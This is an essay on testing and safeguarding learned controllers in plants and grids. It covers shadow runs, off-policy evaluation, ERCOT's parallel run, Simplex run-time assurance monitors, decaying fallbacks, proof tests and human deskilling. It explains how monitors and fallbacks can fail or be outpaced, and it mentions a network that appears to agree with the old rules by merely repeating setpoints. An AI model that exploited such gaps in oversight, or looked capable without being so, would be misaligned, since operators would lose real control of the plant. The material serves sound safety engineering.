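Outages seldom happen at random, so it is essential to know why each one occurred. In the chiller-plant trial, the system sometimes took control away from the learned controller, and investigating these events helped the team find data faults. Hours with faulty sensors make a poor baseline. Outages on the hottest afternoons would be equally misleading, since even hours in the same band can differ in humidity or how long the heat has lasted. The most useful outages have causes unrelated to the plant,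 such as a failed internet connection or a scheduled update.

Natural outages are almost useless for measuring a contribution that matters only in rare disturbances. If a damping function is out of service for 20 hours a year and the grid needs it once a year, the chance that the need falls during an outage is about 0.2% each year.

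## Shadow mode and what it can and cannot show

A switchback test gives each controller a turn at running the plant, which is risky when one of them is untested. In shadow mode, a controller runs on live data, but its outputs go to a log instead of the plant. Engineers mostly use shadow mode to check a new controller before it takes over. They can also run the old controller this way once the AI runs the plant, to track how the two controllers' outputs differ over the years.

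### How a shadow run works

Suppose the chiller plant's old rules are in control and a learned controller is the candidate to replace them. Every five minutes, software sends the candidate a copy of the measurements that the old rules receive. The candidate computes its settings, for example a condenser-water setpoint of 22°C, and a gate blocks the command. The safest gate is a read-only connection, which gives the candidate no route to the equipment even if someone misconfigures the software. The log stores the 22°C beside the 24°C that the old rules applied, together with the inputs, the time and how long the calculation took. Engineers then review the disagreements, usually starting with the largest.

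The tutorial *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes sample code for such a run. The code turns off the candidate's random exploration, so the log contains the action the candidate would normally take. The code also accepts a safety model as input, presumably to check the proposed actions as well as compare them.

In shadow mode, the candidate has to receive a copy of the live feed. Plant archives often hold corrected or compressed values, and a candidate that does well on those may not handle the raw signal.

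A disagreement between the candidate and the old rules isn't necessarily a mistake, since there would be no reason to install a candidate that always agreed with them. But reviewers have to find out why the two differ. If the two differ on 10% of the 288 daily decisions, reviewers get about 29 cases a day, so they will probably have to group the cases by load and weather and look at a few from each group.

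### What it tests well

Shadow mode is good at finding data faults. A live feed contains missing values, readings from frozen sensors and readings in the wrong unit, which engineers have often removed from the training data. Because the candidate can't affect the plant, engineers can also corrupt its copy of the data and see what it proposes. For instance, they can hold one temperature constant for an hour.

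A shadow run also shows whether the candidate produces its output in time. A calculation that takes 40 seconds is fast enough for a decision made every five minutes but too slow for a signal that changes every four seconds. The run does not test the outbound half of the communication path, because the candidate's commands are never sent to the equipment.

Forbidden proposals, those outside the candidate's limits, are equally simple to count. If the candidate makes none in 90 days, or 25,920 decisions, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 25,920 at 95% confidence, which is one a month. This bound assumes that decisions are independent and conditions don't change, so a 90-day trial in winter doesn't show how the candidate would behave in summer.

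Rare inputs are harder to assess because a shadow run includes only the inputs that arrive during it. An event that happens on average once a year has about a 22% chance of occurring during a 90-day run. The log can at least record how often live data fall outside the range of the training data, and what the candidate proposes when they do.

### The plant never responds to the candidate

The next measurements result from the acting controller's choice, whatever the candidate proposes. So the shift Lippi describes, in which a network's own errors move the plant to new states, cannot begin until the candidate takes over.

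Suppose the acting controller holds the condenser water at 24.0°C. The candidate takes the current setpoint as an input and, because of a small error, always proposes a setpoint 0.1°C higher.

| Time | Setpoint in force during the shadow run | Candidate's proposal in shadow | Setpoint with the candidate in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 24.0°C | 24.1°C | 24.1°C |
| 1 hour | 24.0°C | 24.1°C | 25.3°C |
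| 2 hours | 24.0°C | 24.1°C | 26.5°C |
| 4 hours | 24.0°C | 24.1°C | 28.9°C |

If the reviewers ignore differences below 0.5°C, they will find no errors in the shadow run, because the acting controller resets the setpoint to 24.0°C every five minutes, before the candidate's error can build up. When the candidate is in control, nothing resets the setpoint, and it climbs until it reaches a limit.

A candidate can also agree with the old rules most of the time by repeating the current setpoint. If the rules change the setpoint only four times a day, this candidate will match them on 284 of 288 decisions, or almost 99%, but if it were put in control, it would never change the setpoint. A network trained to imitate past decisions can easily learn to do this, because the last setting is usually the best predictor of the next. Scoring the candidate only when the old rules changed something would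 reveal the problem.

Researchers at the reactor builder Framatome and Université Paris-Saclay trained neural networks to imitate an expert predictive controller that adjusts a nuclear reactor's output to follow demand (Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis, 2026, *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning*). When the networks acted alone, several percent of the trajectories were infeasible, whichever network design was used. When a network instead supplied a starting point for the expert controller's own calculation, every trajectory was feasible, performance was close to optimal, and the calculation took about 15% less time than it did without the network.

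*Real-time reinforcement learning for turbulent state-dependent control in a bluff-body wake* (2025) more directly separates a controller's actions from feedback. A learned controller reduced drag and saved energy in turbulent flow behind a blunt body. Replaying its recorded actions in a new run with a different starting state failed to stabilise the flow and lost most of the benefit. The actions had worked because each one responded to the flow at that moment, so a log of sensible-looking actions is weak evidence of what a controller would achieve.

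Shadow data are sometimes enough. *Demonstration Calibrated Port-Hamiltonian Retuning for Manipulation Policies* (2026) used recorded demonstrations to calculate a scaling factor for a robot arm's actions, without letting the arm's controller act. Repeating the calculation with the controller in charge changed the factor by no more than 0.05, and the arm succeeded about equally often with either value. This was a favourable case because the method needed only one number and the demonstrations covered much the same situations that the controller met when it acted. Shadow data don't provide that coverage for a cooling controller that saves energy by running the plant differently.

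### Estimating one controller's results from another's records

Off-policy evaluation is a family of statistical methods for estimating how one controller would have performed from records made while another was acting. The basic method looks for records in which the acting controller happened to do what the candidate would have done, and gives each of them extra weight to stand in for the records where it did something else:

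V̂ = (1/n) Σ wᵢrᵢ, where wᵢ = π(aᵢ|sᵢ) / μ(aᵢ|sᵢ)

- V̂ is the estimated average result for the candidate, and n is the number of records.
- rᵢ is the result in record i, such as the energy used.
- aᵢ is the action that the acting controller took, and sᵢ is the set of conditions at the time.
- π is the candidate's probability of taking that action in those conditions.
- μ is the acting controller's probability of taking it.

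Suppose the acting controller randomly sets the condenser water to 24°C on 95% of decisions and to 23°C on the other 5%, while the candidate would always choose 23°C. Records at 24°C get a weight of 0, and records at 23°C get a weight of 1/0.05 = 20. About 50 of 1,000 records match the candidate's choice, so the effective number of records, (Σw)²/Σw², is 1,000²/(50 × 400) = 50. If the result varies with a standard deviation of 10%, the standard error is at best about 1.4%, compared with 0.3% for 1,000 records with the candidate in control.

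That covers a single decision. Estimating the effect of a whole sequence requires the acting controller to match the candidate at every step, and the probabilities of matching multiply. If each decision independently has a 50% chance of matching, the two controllers match for a full hour of five-minute decisions once in 4,096 hours. Even at 90% agreement, they would match for a whole day about once in 15 trillion days. A daily switchback test avoids this problem by choosing the controller at random once a day rather than 288 times, so the candidate's full sequence of actions occurs on half the days.

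Many industrial controllers, like Trane's rules in the chiller-plant trial, are deterministic. If such a controller's settings never match the candidate's, every weight is zero and the records give no information about the candidate's choices. If the settings sometimes match, the records show the results of the candidate's choices only where switching controllers would make no difference. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026), which concerns systems that rank items for users, finds that all existing estimators fail badly with such records. It mentions an earlier approach that pooled data from several countries or hospitals to supply the missing variety. A company with many buildings could pool its records if the buildings use different rules, but other differences between the buildings could also affect the results.

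The alternative is to fit a model that predicts the result of any action and use it to estimate the results of the candidate's actions. This "direct method" always produces an estimate, but for settings that nobody has tried, the estimate is a guess. A doubly robust estimator combines the model with the weights. If the model predicts an average of 880 kWh an hour for the candidate, but real use in the weighted matching records is 15 kWh above the model's predictions, the estimate becomes 895 kWh. With enough data, the estimate is right if either the model or the probabilities are right. Combining them doesn't help when the log is deterministic, because there are no matching records to correct the model.

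*Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) points out that the acting controller's probabilities greatly affect the estimation error when data are limited, so it makes sense to design them in advance. In a plant, that could mean adding small random changes to a few setpoints, within limits that engineers consider harmless, and logging the probability of every choice. Without these probabilities, later analysts have to guess the weights.

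### From simulation to full control

Shadow mode leaves out the plant's response, so it belongs in the middle of a longer sequence of tests. The *Deep Reinforcement Learning* tutorial puts tests on stored data, simulator stress tests and replay in a digital twin before shadow mode, and a limited live deployment after it. Hardware-in-the-loop testing, which connects real control equipment to a simulated plant, also belongs before shadow mode. Industry has no settled pass marks for these stages. Huffman (2025), in *TAIGR*, reports that many vendors at an Idaho National Laboratory workshop acknowledged that there was no systematic way to evaluate the risks of AI in grid operations. The following criteria would be reasonable.

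| Stage | What is new | Evidence for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The candidate's actions affect a modelled plant | It keeps within limits in normal and extreme scenarios, in a simulator that engineers have checked against the real plant |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Real devices and communications | Control stays stable when messages arrive late or not at all |
| Shadow mode | Live data | No missed deadlines or forbidden proposals over the main operating conditions, and an explanation for the large disagreements |
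| Operator advice | The plant responds to the recommendations that operators accept | Operators use most of the advice, give reasons for rejecting the rest, and see the predicted effect |
| Bounded control | The candidate acts directly, within narrow limits or for short periods | A measured benefit, few overrides and a successful return to the old controller |
| Full control | The whole operating range | Continued monitoring, with a return to an earlier stage after major changes |

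Before the advice stage, the candidate's actions affect only a simulated plant, so the results depend heavily on the simulator's accuracy. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) describes a controller for a factory's heat and power units and its heat storage. Over two days, the simulated energy use differed from the measured use by 6% for electricity and 5% for gas. These errors are small for a simulator but as large as many energy savings. The learned controller ran stably when it took over the real system, in a test where the researchers fixed the production mode and energy demand so that outside changes would not distort the results.

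Hardware tests catch a different class of fault. Sandia National Laboratories developed an AI system that steadies grid voltage by coordinating solar inverters and batteries. According to *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady*, in Sandia Lab News, computer simulations don't really capture communication problems, so the team connected commercial inverters to a simulated grid and tested the controller with late messages and slow links. The team then tested it at two field sites in Texas. At one, they ran the controller for an entire day and left it off for another, and an engineer said the improvement in voltage was visible on the graphs. Load and sunshine may have differed between the two days, so the comparison is weak evidence, but it included the grid's real response to the controller, which a shadow run cannot include.

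At a Japanese chemical plant, a learned controller advised operators for much longer. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes a tower that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and recover as much waste heat as possible. ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa trained the controller in a simulator built from plant data, and engineers trained it further if its behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear. Operators then reviewed its recommendations for six months and typed in the ones they accepted.

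In January 2022 the controller took over the valves within rule-based limits and ran for 35 days with no manual takeover and no product outside specification. Over the following year, it handled a seasonal temperature range of about 40°C and used about 40% less steam than manual control. ENEOS says the controller has run for more than four years without problems related to the model.

Six months of advice tested more than six months of shadow mode would have, because the tower responded to every setting the operators entered. It tested less than closed-loop control would have, because the operators filtered out recommendations they disliked, and those might have taken the tower into new operating conditions. The long record afterwards is good evidence of reliability but weaker evidence of a lasting benefit, because the 40% saving comes from an early comparison with manual control. If the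 saving had since fallen to 25%, the controller could still have run for four years without a problem. Yokogawa, which sells the technology, sponsored the article.

The advice stage also fails if operators ignore the advice, because a recommendation that nobody applies is in effect another shadow record and doesn't show how the grid would respond. Swissgrid's control room hardly used its balancing tool at first. Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* reports that the company brought in interns to help in the control room, which raised the tool's usage until the automatic version was ready.

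Published results from pure shadow runs of learned controllers are scarce. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) found that field applications of reinforcement learning in areas including building control are rare, and few are adequately documented. Companies may well be running controllers in shadow without publishing the disagreement rates.

### The Texas grid's parallel run in 2025

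The most thoroughly documented recent parallel run in the power industry involved conventional optimisation software, not AI. In December 2025 ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, replaced the software that determines every five minutes what each power plant and battery should do. The new software schedules energy and reserves together. In *Real-Time Co-optimization Update*, Mereness (2025) called it the most significant change to the market's design since 2010.

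Trials began in May 2025 with checks that companies could send the right data. On 7 July, ERCOT started "open-loop" runs, in which the new system calculated dispatch instructions from real companies' offers while the old system kept running the grid. In its notice of the plan, ERCOT (2025) asked the companies for parallel offers and production-quality measurements every week. Each company had to show separately that some of its equipment could follow the new signals. Every phase had exit criteria, and ERCOT published scorecards of the companies' progress.

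An open-loop run can show that offers arrive, the calculation finishes in time and the instructions look sensible. It can't show whether the new system holds the grid's frequency steady, because no power plant follows its instructions. ERCOT therefore let the new system run the whole grid for two hours on the morning of 11 September, sending dispatch instructions every five minutes and frequency-control signals every four seconds. Mereness reported that the test succeeded. ERCOT planned to judge success by analysis and engineering judgement, and his update gives no numerical pass mark for frequency.

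After this successful test, ERCOT scheduled a second one for 30 October. *Live production two-hour test for RTC+B closed-loop frequency control* (ERCOT, 2025) gives its purpose as observing changes to the frequency-control tuning and re-testing functions before the launch. So even after two months of open-loop runs, two hours of real control revealed things to adjust. In another notice, ERCOT (2025) warned that its dashboards and reports would be wrong during the test because they would still show data from the old system. A plant that switches controllers could easily keep monitoring the old one without noticing.

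The new system went live on 5 December. According to ERCOT's *Draft General Session Minutes of the Board of Directors Meeting* (2026), Mereness told the board three days later that the transition had been smooth, with minor violations of the market rules to resolve by the end of January. Slides published by ESIG (2026), an association of grid engineers, show fewer active and binding transmission constraints than in November. This is consistent with what the software should do, but weather and demand also differed between the two months.

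### Running the old controller in shadow

Once the AI is in charge, operators can run the old controller in shadow mode by sending it a copy of the live data. They can then log how much the two controllers disagree, such as the average gap between their condenser-water setpoints. They can also log an estimate of the AI's benefit, using a model to predict how much energy the plant would have used with the old controller's settings. Unlike a switchback test, shadow mode gives up none of the saving, so it can run all the time.

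The disagreement between the AI and the old rules can change for several reasons. If the average gap between their setpoints falls from 2.5°C to 0.5°C over three years, retraining may have made the AI more like the old rules, someone may have narrowed its permitted range, or the weather may have left less room for improvement. A copy of the AI frozen on the day it took over, also running in shadow, helps to distinguish these causes. If the frozen copy still differs from the old rules by 2.5°C, the weather is probably not the reason.

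The estimated benefit is less trustworthy because the old controller, now in shadow, responds to conditions that the AI created. Suppose the AI cools a building early, using 300 kWh before 6 a.m. and 500 kWh afterwards. If the old controller had been in charge, it would have used nothing before 6 a.m. and 900 kWh afterwards, so the AI saved 100 kWh. In shadow mode, however, the building is already cool at 6 a.m., so the old controller's logged demand is only 500 kWh. Compared with that figure, the AI appears to have used 300 kWh more.

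Shadow mode can also exaggerate disagreement when the shadow controller has a memory, as PID controllers do. If the AI deliberately holds water at 8°C while a shadow PID controller has a setpoint of 7°C, the PID controller's sum of past errors grows at every step and its logged output climbs to its maximum. The disagreement looks worse every hour, although neither controller has changed. Engineers can avoid this by regularly resetting the shadow controller's memory to match the plant.

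The early-cooling error is smaller if the old rules control their own simulated building, which restarts from measured temperatures once a day. But this needs a good model of how the plant behaves under the old settings, and that model goes out of date just as a before-and-after baseline does. Using the model's prediction for the AI as well as for the old rules cancels some of the resulting errors, but the estimated benefit then no longer depends on meter readings, so it won't fall if the AI's choices start costing more than the model predicts.

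For these reasons the estimate drifts even if both controllers stay the same. Like any simulated baseline, it needs regular checks against days when the old controller runs the plant. If the model's estimate of energy use on those days is 4% above the meter reading, the operator can correct the rest of the series by that amount. The old rules also need maintenance, because a rule that refers to a removed sensor will produce meaningless commands. A shadow log would show that fault within a day, but it would not show that a valve had stopped responding to the old controller, because the old controller's commands never reach the valve in shadow mode.

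## Fallback controllers, dormant faults and handover

The old controller can protect the plant only if it takes over early enough, even if every valve still responds to it. Run-time assurance automates this takeover, and its classic design is the Simplex architecture.

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes an architecture with a high-performance controller that nobody can guarantee to be safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that decides which one runs the system. Engineers first used this architecture to try out complex new controllers on safety-critical systems. In the chiller plant, the learned controller would be the high-performance controller and the old rules would be the safe one.

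### The switching condition

The monitor must act before the plant reaches a limit, because inertia can carry the plant past it. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) therefore distinguishes admissible states, which are within all the limits, from recoverable states, where the safe controller can keep the plant within the limits from then on.

Suppose the chilled water must stay below 9°C. If the old rules take over on a hot day, they start a second chiller, which needs ten minutes to deliver cooling. In that time the water can warm by 0.1°C a minute, or 1°C in total, so the old rules have to take over by 8.0°C. At 8.4°C the water is still within the limit, but the old rules could no longer keep it there. The monitor checks only every five minutes, and the water can warm by another 0.5°C between checks, so the monitor has to switch to the old rules at 7.5°C.

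That fixed margin, the fastest possible change multiplied by the time between checks, is a common rule but a cautious one. It hands over at 7.6°C even if the AI is about to cool the water. A less cautious monitor looks at the action the AI proposes. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) writes the rule in one line, here with R for the set of recoverable states:

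applied action = the AI's action if the predicted next state is in R, otherwise the fallback's action

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) explains the same check as a thought experiment in which the complex controller, here the AI, runs for one more interval and the safe controller runs from then on. If the plant would stay safe throughout, the AI may run for that interval. If the plant starts in a recoverable state and the check is right every time, the plant never leaves the recoverable set.

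Computing R is the difficult part. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes the usual trade-off between predicting the plant's behaviour during operation, which takes a lot of computation, and using a fixed safe set, which takes little computation to check but reduces performance.

### A test on a simulated microgrid

Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, avoided most of that computation by using a barrier certificate. This is a function h of the plant's state that is negative in every unsafe state, and whose positive values mark states that the safe controller can hold. In the chilled-water example, 8.0 minus the temperature would do the job. Their monitor switches to the safe controller if

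ĥ(x, u) − λ(u) ≤ 0

- x is the present state and u is the action that the AI proposes.
- ĥ is the predicted value of h one step later.
- λ is the largest error that the prediction could have.

If the water is at 7.3°C and the proposed action would warm it by 0.4°C, ĥ is 0.3. If the prediction could be wrong by 0.2, subtracting that leaves 0.1, so the AI keeps control. The monitor also switches if any measured quantity could cross an operating limit within one step.

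The team tested the method on a microgrid, a small local power network, in an industry-standard real-time simulator. A neural network controlled the voltage of a solar inverter. The fallback was a conventional droop controller, which adjusts output in proportion to the deviation. The voltage had to stay within 3% of 0.48 kV, and the controllers acted every 3.2 milliseconds.

To test the switch, the team replaced the neural network with a dummy that kept pushing the voltage up. Over 100 runs, the monitor handed over control at an average of 0.4921 kV, less than 0.5% below the limit and about three steps, or 9 milliseconds, before the voltage would have crossed it. Switching this late sacrificed very little performance for safety.

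With only the solar inverter connected, the neural network brought the voltage to its target in 67.5 milliseconds on average, compared with 102.3 for the droop controller, and then held it about four times as closely. It never triggered the switch in any of the runs that compared the two, so ordinary operation would not have shown whether the fallback worked.

The safety proof depends on a mathematical model of the microgrid. With the solar inverter alone, the model's voltages differed from the simulator's by at most 0.08%, well inside the margin. A real network that had aged for five years might differ more from the model, and the monitor could then switch too late.

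### Rapid switching and sudden jumps

A monitor with a single threshold can switch repeatedly between the AI and the old rules, which engineers call chattering. For example, the old rules take over at 7.5°C and cool the water to 7.4°C, the AI returns and warms it again, and five minutes later the monitor switches back to the old rules. Chattering wears out equipment, and machines that need a minimum time between starts, like the chillers in the DeepMind and Trane trial, can't respond to such frequent switching.

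The usual solution is to make the condition for returning control to the AI stricter than the condition for removing it. Damare and colleagues return control only if h is large enough to stay positive for several steps at its current rate of change. If the water is changing by 0.02°C a minute and the operator wants an hour without another switch, h must be at least 60 × 0.02 = 1.2, so by this test the AI returns at 6.8°C. They also require a greater distance from the operating limits. The return rule doesn't affect safety, because the fallback is in charge while the monitor waits, but setting it too strictly reduces savings.

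Each switch can also jolt the plant, because an idle PID controller's term for accumulated errors goes out of date. Suppose the AI is holding a valve at 60% open, while that term is still 30% from last winter. If the term for the present error adds 5%, the valve drops from 60% to 35% at handover.

To prevent the jump, engineers make the idle controller track the valve. At every step, they set its accumulated term to the actual valve position minus the term for the present error, in this case 60 − 5 = 55%. Its output is then 60% when it takes over, and it moves the valve gradually from there. When the captain of China Airlines Flight 006 disconnected the autopilot, by contrast, nothing took over its correction.

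If the AI's last command was the problem, the fallback should start from the last safe position or act abruptly on purpose, rather than continue smoothly from that command. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of an aircraft ground-collision avoidance system whose backup is a predefined roll and pull-up.

Switching controllers doesn't change the physical state of the plant. If the AI has let a cold-water store run nearly empty by 3 p.m. because it expects a cool evening, the old rules take over with a nearly empty store, even if the valves move smoothly during the switch.

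### How an unused fallback decays

A Simplex design protects the plant from faults in the complex controller, but *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out that the guarantee holds only if the safe controller and the monitor work. They can also fail along with the AI. If the chilled-water sensor reads 1°C too low, all three receive the same wrong temperature. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) says designers should analyse shared sensors, power supplies, processors, communications and timing, and show that the fallback can keep the plant safe.

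Such an analysis describes the plant as it was at the time. Engineers then keep improving the plant for the active controller, and each sensible change can remove something the fallback controller needs.

**Retuning.** Engineers adjust the regulatory controllers to suit the AI's small, frequent setpoint changes. If the plant falls back to the old rules, which make a few large changes a day, the retuned loops may overshoot or oscillate.

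**Resizing.** A plant has two chillers that can each remove 600 kW of heat. Under the old rules, the hottest afternoon needs 1,100 kW, but the AI cuts that peak to 900 kW by cooling the building early. When one chiller wears out, the owner saves money by replacing it with a 400 kW model. The plant can now remove 1,000 kW, which is enough with the AI but 100 kW too little without it.

**Using up the margin.** The owner might instead keep both large chillers and lease the spare 300 kW of cooling to a tenant with a server room. The old rules would then need 1,400 kW on the hottest afternoon, but the plant can deliver only 1,200 kW.

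In the last two cases every part of the fallback works, in that the software runs, the valves respond and the chillers start. But the recoverable set has shrunk, perhaps to nothing on a hot day, and a monitor with the old threshold cannot detect this. If a replacement chiller takes 15 minutes to deliver cooling instead of 10, the water can reach 9.5°C after a handover at 8.0°C.

Operators at Google's data centres could leave AI mode whenever they wanted, but that option is only as useful as the rules they return to. Anyone who proposes a new chiller, a new tenant or new tuning should therefore have to show, at least in simulation, that the fallback rules can still run the plant on its design day, the hottest day it is built for.

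### Proof tests

Changes are recorded, but a valve can also seize or a relay fail without anyone changing anything. If the AI never uses that valve or relay, this is a dormant fault, and only a demand or a test will reveal it. Safety engineers call a periodic test for such faults a proof test.

Let λ be the rate at which such faults occur and T the time between tests. A fault is equally likely to arise early or late in the interval, so it waits T/2 on average before a test finds it. About λT faults occur per interval, so the fraction of time for which the function is unavailable is

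average unavailability ≈ λT × (T/2) / T = λT/2

With 0.1 failures a year, the function is unavailable about 5% of the time if tested yearly and 1.25% if tested quarterly. These figures use the approximation λT/2, where λ is the failure rate and T is the time between tests. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) derives the exact formula, 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT), for the case where repairs take little time. The approximation is very accurate when tests are frequent but overstates unavailability when they are rare.

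| Time between tests | λT/2 | Exact value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.25% | 1.24% |
| 1 year | 5% | 4.8% |
| 5 years | 25% | 21% |
| 10 years | 50% | 37% |

The chance of a fault rises between tests, which the average doesn't show. Just after a yearly test the function almost certainly works, but just before the next one the chance of a fault is 9.5%. The test date therefore matters for seasonal plants. A cooling fallback needed mostly in July has a 0.8% chance of being broken then if it was last tested in June, but an 8.8% chance if it was last tested the previous August, even though the two tests cost the same.

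Switchback testing also serves as proof testing, with no additional tests. If a plant goes back to the old rules on a random 10% of days, it discovers a fault in them after about ten days instead of six months, and their unavailability is about 0.3%.

*Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) lists the usual assumptions behind these figures: failures occur at a constant rate, demands come no more than once a year, repairs follow detection, and testing takes negligible time. It allows for faults that tests miss and only a real demand reveals. The λT/2 formula, however, assumes that tests find every fault, which is often its weakest point.

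*Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from the UK's workplace safety regulator, HSE, explains why tests miss faults. Some parts, such as canisters of explosion-suppressing powder, can't survive a test. Others can't be reached while the process is running, or are dangerous to the people testing them. Suppose a yearly test finds 80% of the possible faults, and the rest wait for an overhaul every ten years. The unavailability is then 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 14%. Testing every three months would cut it only to 11%. Faults that the test can't find cause nearly all of the remaining unavailability, so a test that finds more of them would help far more than testing more often.

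A learned component fits the formula even less well. A relay fails and stays failed, so a rate per year describes it reasonably well. A frozen neural network doesn't wear out. It gives the same answer to the same inputs every time, and its failures are wrong answers to particular inputs. If it goes wrong only above 38°C, monthly tests at 20°C will all pass for a decade, and the later ones will add no evidence to the first.

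It may also fail when it is most needed. Suppose a learned damping function fails only in the most stressed 1% of hours, but half of all demands come in those hours. It will fail half the times the grid needs it, even though its 99% availability is higher than that of the relay with yearly tests. The λT/2 formula assumes that demands occur independently of the fault, but here grid stress causes both.

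Retraining adds another problem because a fault can arrive with an update instead of building up over time. Testing learned components under a planned set of conditions and after each update is therefore more useful than testing them every few months. Test conditions also matter for conventional equipment such as the undersized chiller, which would pass any test on a mild day.

A backup gives less protection when it shares weaknesses with the part it backs up. Jahanian gives the example of two identical valves, each unavailable 0.66% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are unavailable only 0.004% of the time. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that correlated faults and design faults are common in learned components, so a second copy of the network adds little protection. This is a good reason to use a different kind of fallback, even a crude one.

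### The human fallback

In many plants the last fallback is a person. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation takes away what that person needs to do the job, and process operators were her main example.

Her argument begins with manual skill, which deteriorates without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, in as few actions as possible, while an inexperienced one makes it oscillate around the target. An expert who has spent years watching a screen may therefore perform like a beginner. He may also be unable to tell whether a strange response comes from the plant or from his own clumsy correction. He takes over when something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

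Operators' knowledge also decays, because people best recall what they use often. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge observed that manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone called to the controls in an emergency has to act without that preparation.

The operator also can't make up for this by watching closely. Bainbridge cited experiments from 1950 showing that even highly motivated people can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators write down readings doesn't help much, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. If the computer was installed because it decides better and faster than a person, the person can't check its decisions in real time.

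She also noted that the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators, and she doubted that later generations would have the same skills. A company can therefore remove manual work, see no harm for ten years and wrongly conclude that the skills were unnecessary.

In the chilled-water example, a handover at 8.0°C leaves ten minutes before the water reaches its limit, less time than Bainbridge's operators took just to get a feel for the plant. The automatic fallback therefore has to act first to give the person time. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap, and a reliable automatic response where a failure develops within seconds. She wrote that the process should not be built if such a response was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

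### Experiments on returning to manual control

Later researchers tested part of this argument by automating a task and then taking the automation away. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise their earlier meta-analysis of 18 such studies. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people did worse when it failed and were less aware of what was going on. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

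Individual experiments show smaller and less consistent losses of manual skill than the slogan suggests. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had 56 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for five 40-minute blocks. Three groups had automated help with faults in the middle three blocks, and everyone worked manually in the first and last. Students whose aid had carried out the repairs controlled the oxygen level slightly worse in the last block than in the first, while those with less automated aids improved. The published statistics imply that this contrast explains about a tenth of the relevant variance. The share of correct diagnoses didn't fall significantly in any group.

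The results were more worrying when the aid gave one wrong diagnosis. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 accepted that diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed the fault correctly. Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to see the mistake, so a log of the screens they checked would have made their supervision look proper.

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) used a larger sample of 204 students in simulated air traffic control. For half of them, the automation resolved conflicts between aircraft; for the others, it only highlighted aircraft that might conflict. The automation missed six of the 30 conflicts. Students with the more automated version resolved a similar share of the missed conflicts but took 12.1 seconds longer to do so. The effect size was d = 0.46, meaning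 about two-thirds of the students with less automation were faster than the average student with more. Several of the team's earlier findings on how fatigue and trust affect performance did not replicate.

This experiment may understate the problem for plant controllers. Its automation missed one conflict in five, which keeps people alert in a way that one failure in three years does not. But its subjects were students with about an hour's training, so it may also overstate the problem for experienced operators.

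The main contrary evidence comes from *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020), in which licensed nuclear crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope plant simulator. More automation didn't worsen their handling of failures, and their situation awareness improved. Wickens and colleagues replied that the automation itself never failed; a valve in the plant did, and the automation kept helping the crews deal with it. They also noted that eight crews per condition may be too few to detect a difference, and that the crews' own ratings suggested they felt more out of the loop.

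A study in which the AI keeps working can't show how people cope without it, so it can't settle questions about handover. Wickens and colleagues concede that their meta-analysis lacked real operators in complex settings and call the question open, so the size of the effect in a real control room is unknown.

None of these experiments lasted long enough to measure the slow loss of skill that Bainbridge described. The best long-term evidence comes from medicine, where AI helps doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, during colonoscopies. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes Budzyń and colleagues' study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before AI was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after.

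The drop is large, but the study compared different patients at different times. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports that the rate with AI was 25.3%, also below the earlier rate without it. Either the loss of skill outweighed the AI's help, or something else, such as the mix of patients, had changed too.

Two other studies found no clear decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after AI use. The six experienced doctors found larger polyps in 28.3% of examinations before and 27.2% after, an odds ratio of 0.93 (95% range 0.76 to 1.12). This makes a fall as steep as the Polish one (0.69) unlikely, but a drop to about 23% would still fit the data. *Long-term impact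 of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) also found that detection without AI did not decline over three years at a single centre. Only half of the centre's examination rooms had AI, so its doctors probably kept practising without it.

Detecting polyps is a different skill from stabilising a distillation tower. These studies make rapid, severe deskilling seem less likely than the Polish figures alone do, and they provide weak evidence that regular unassisted work may protect against it.

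### Scheduled manual operation

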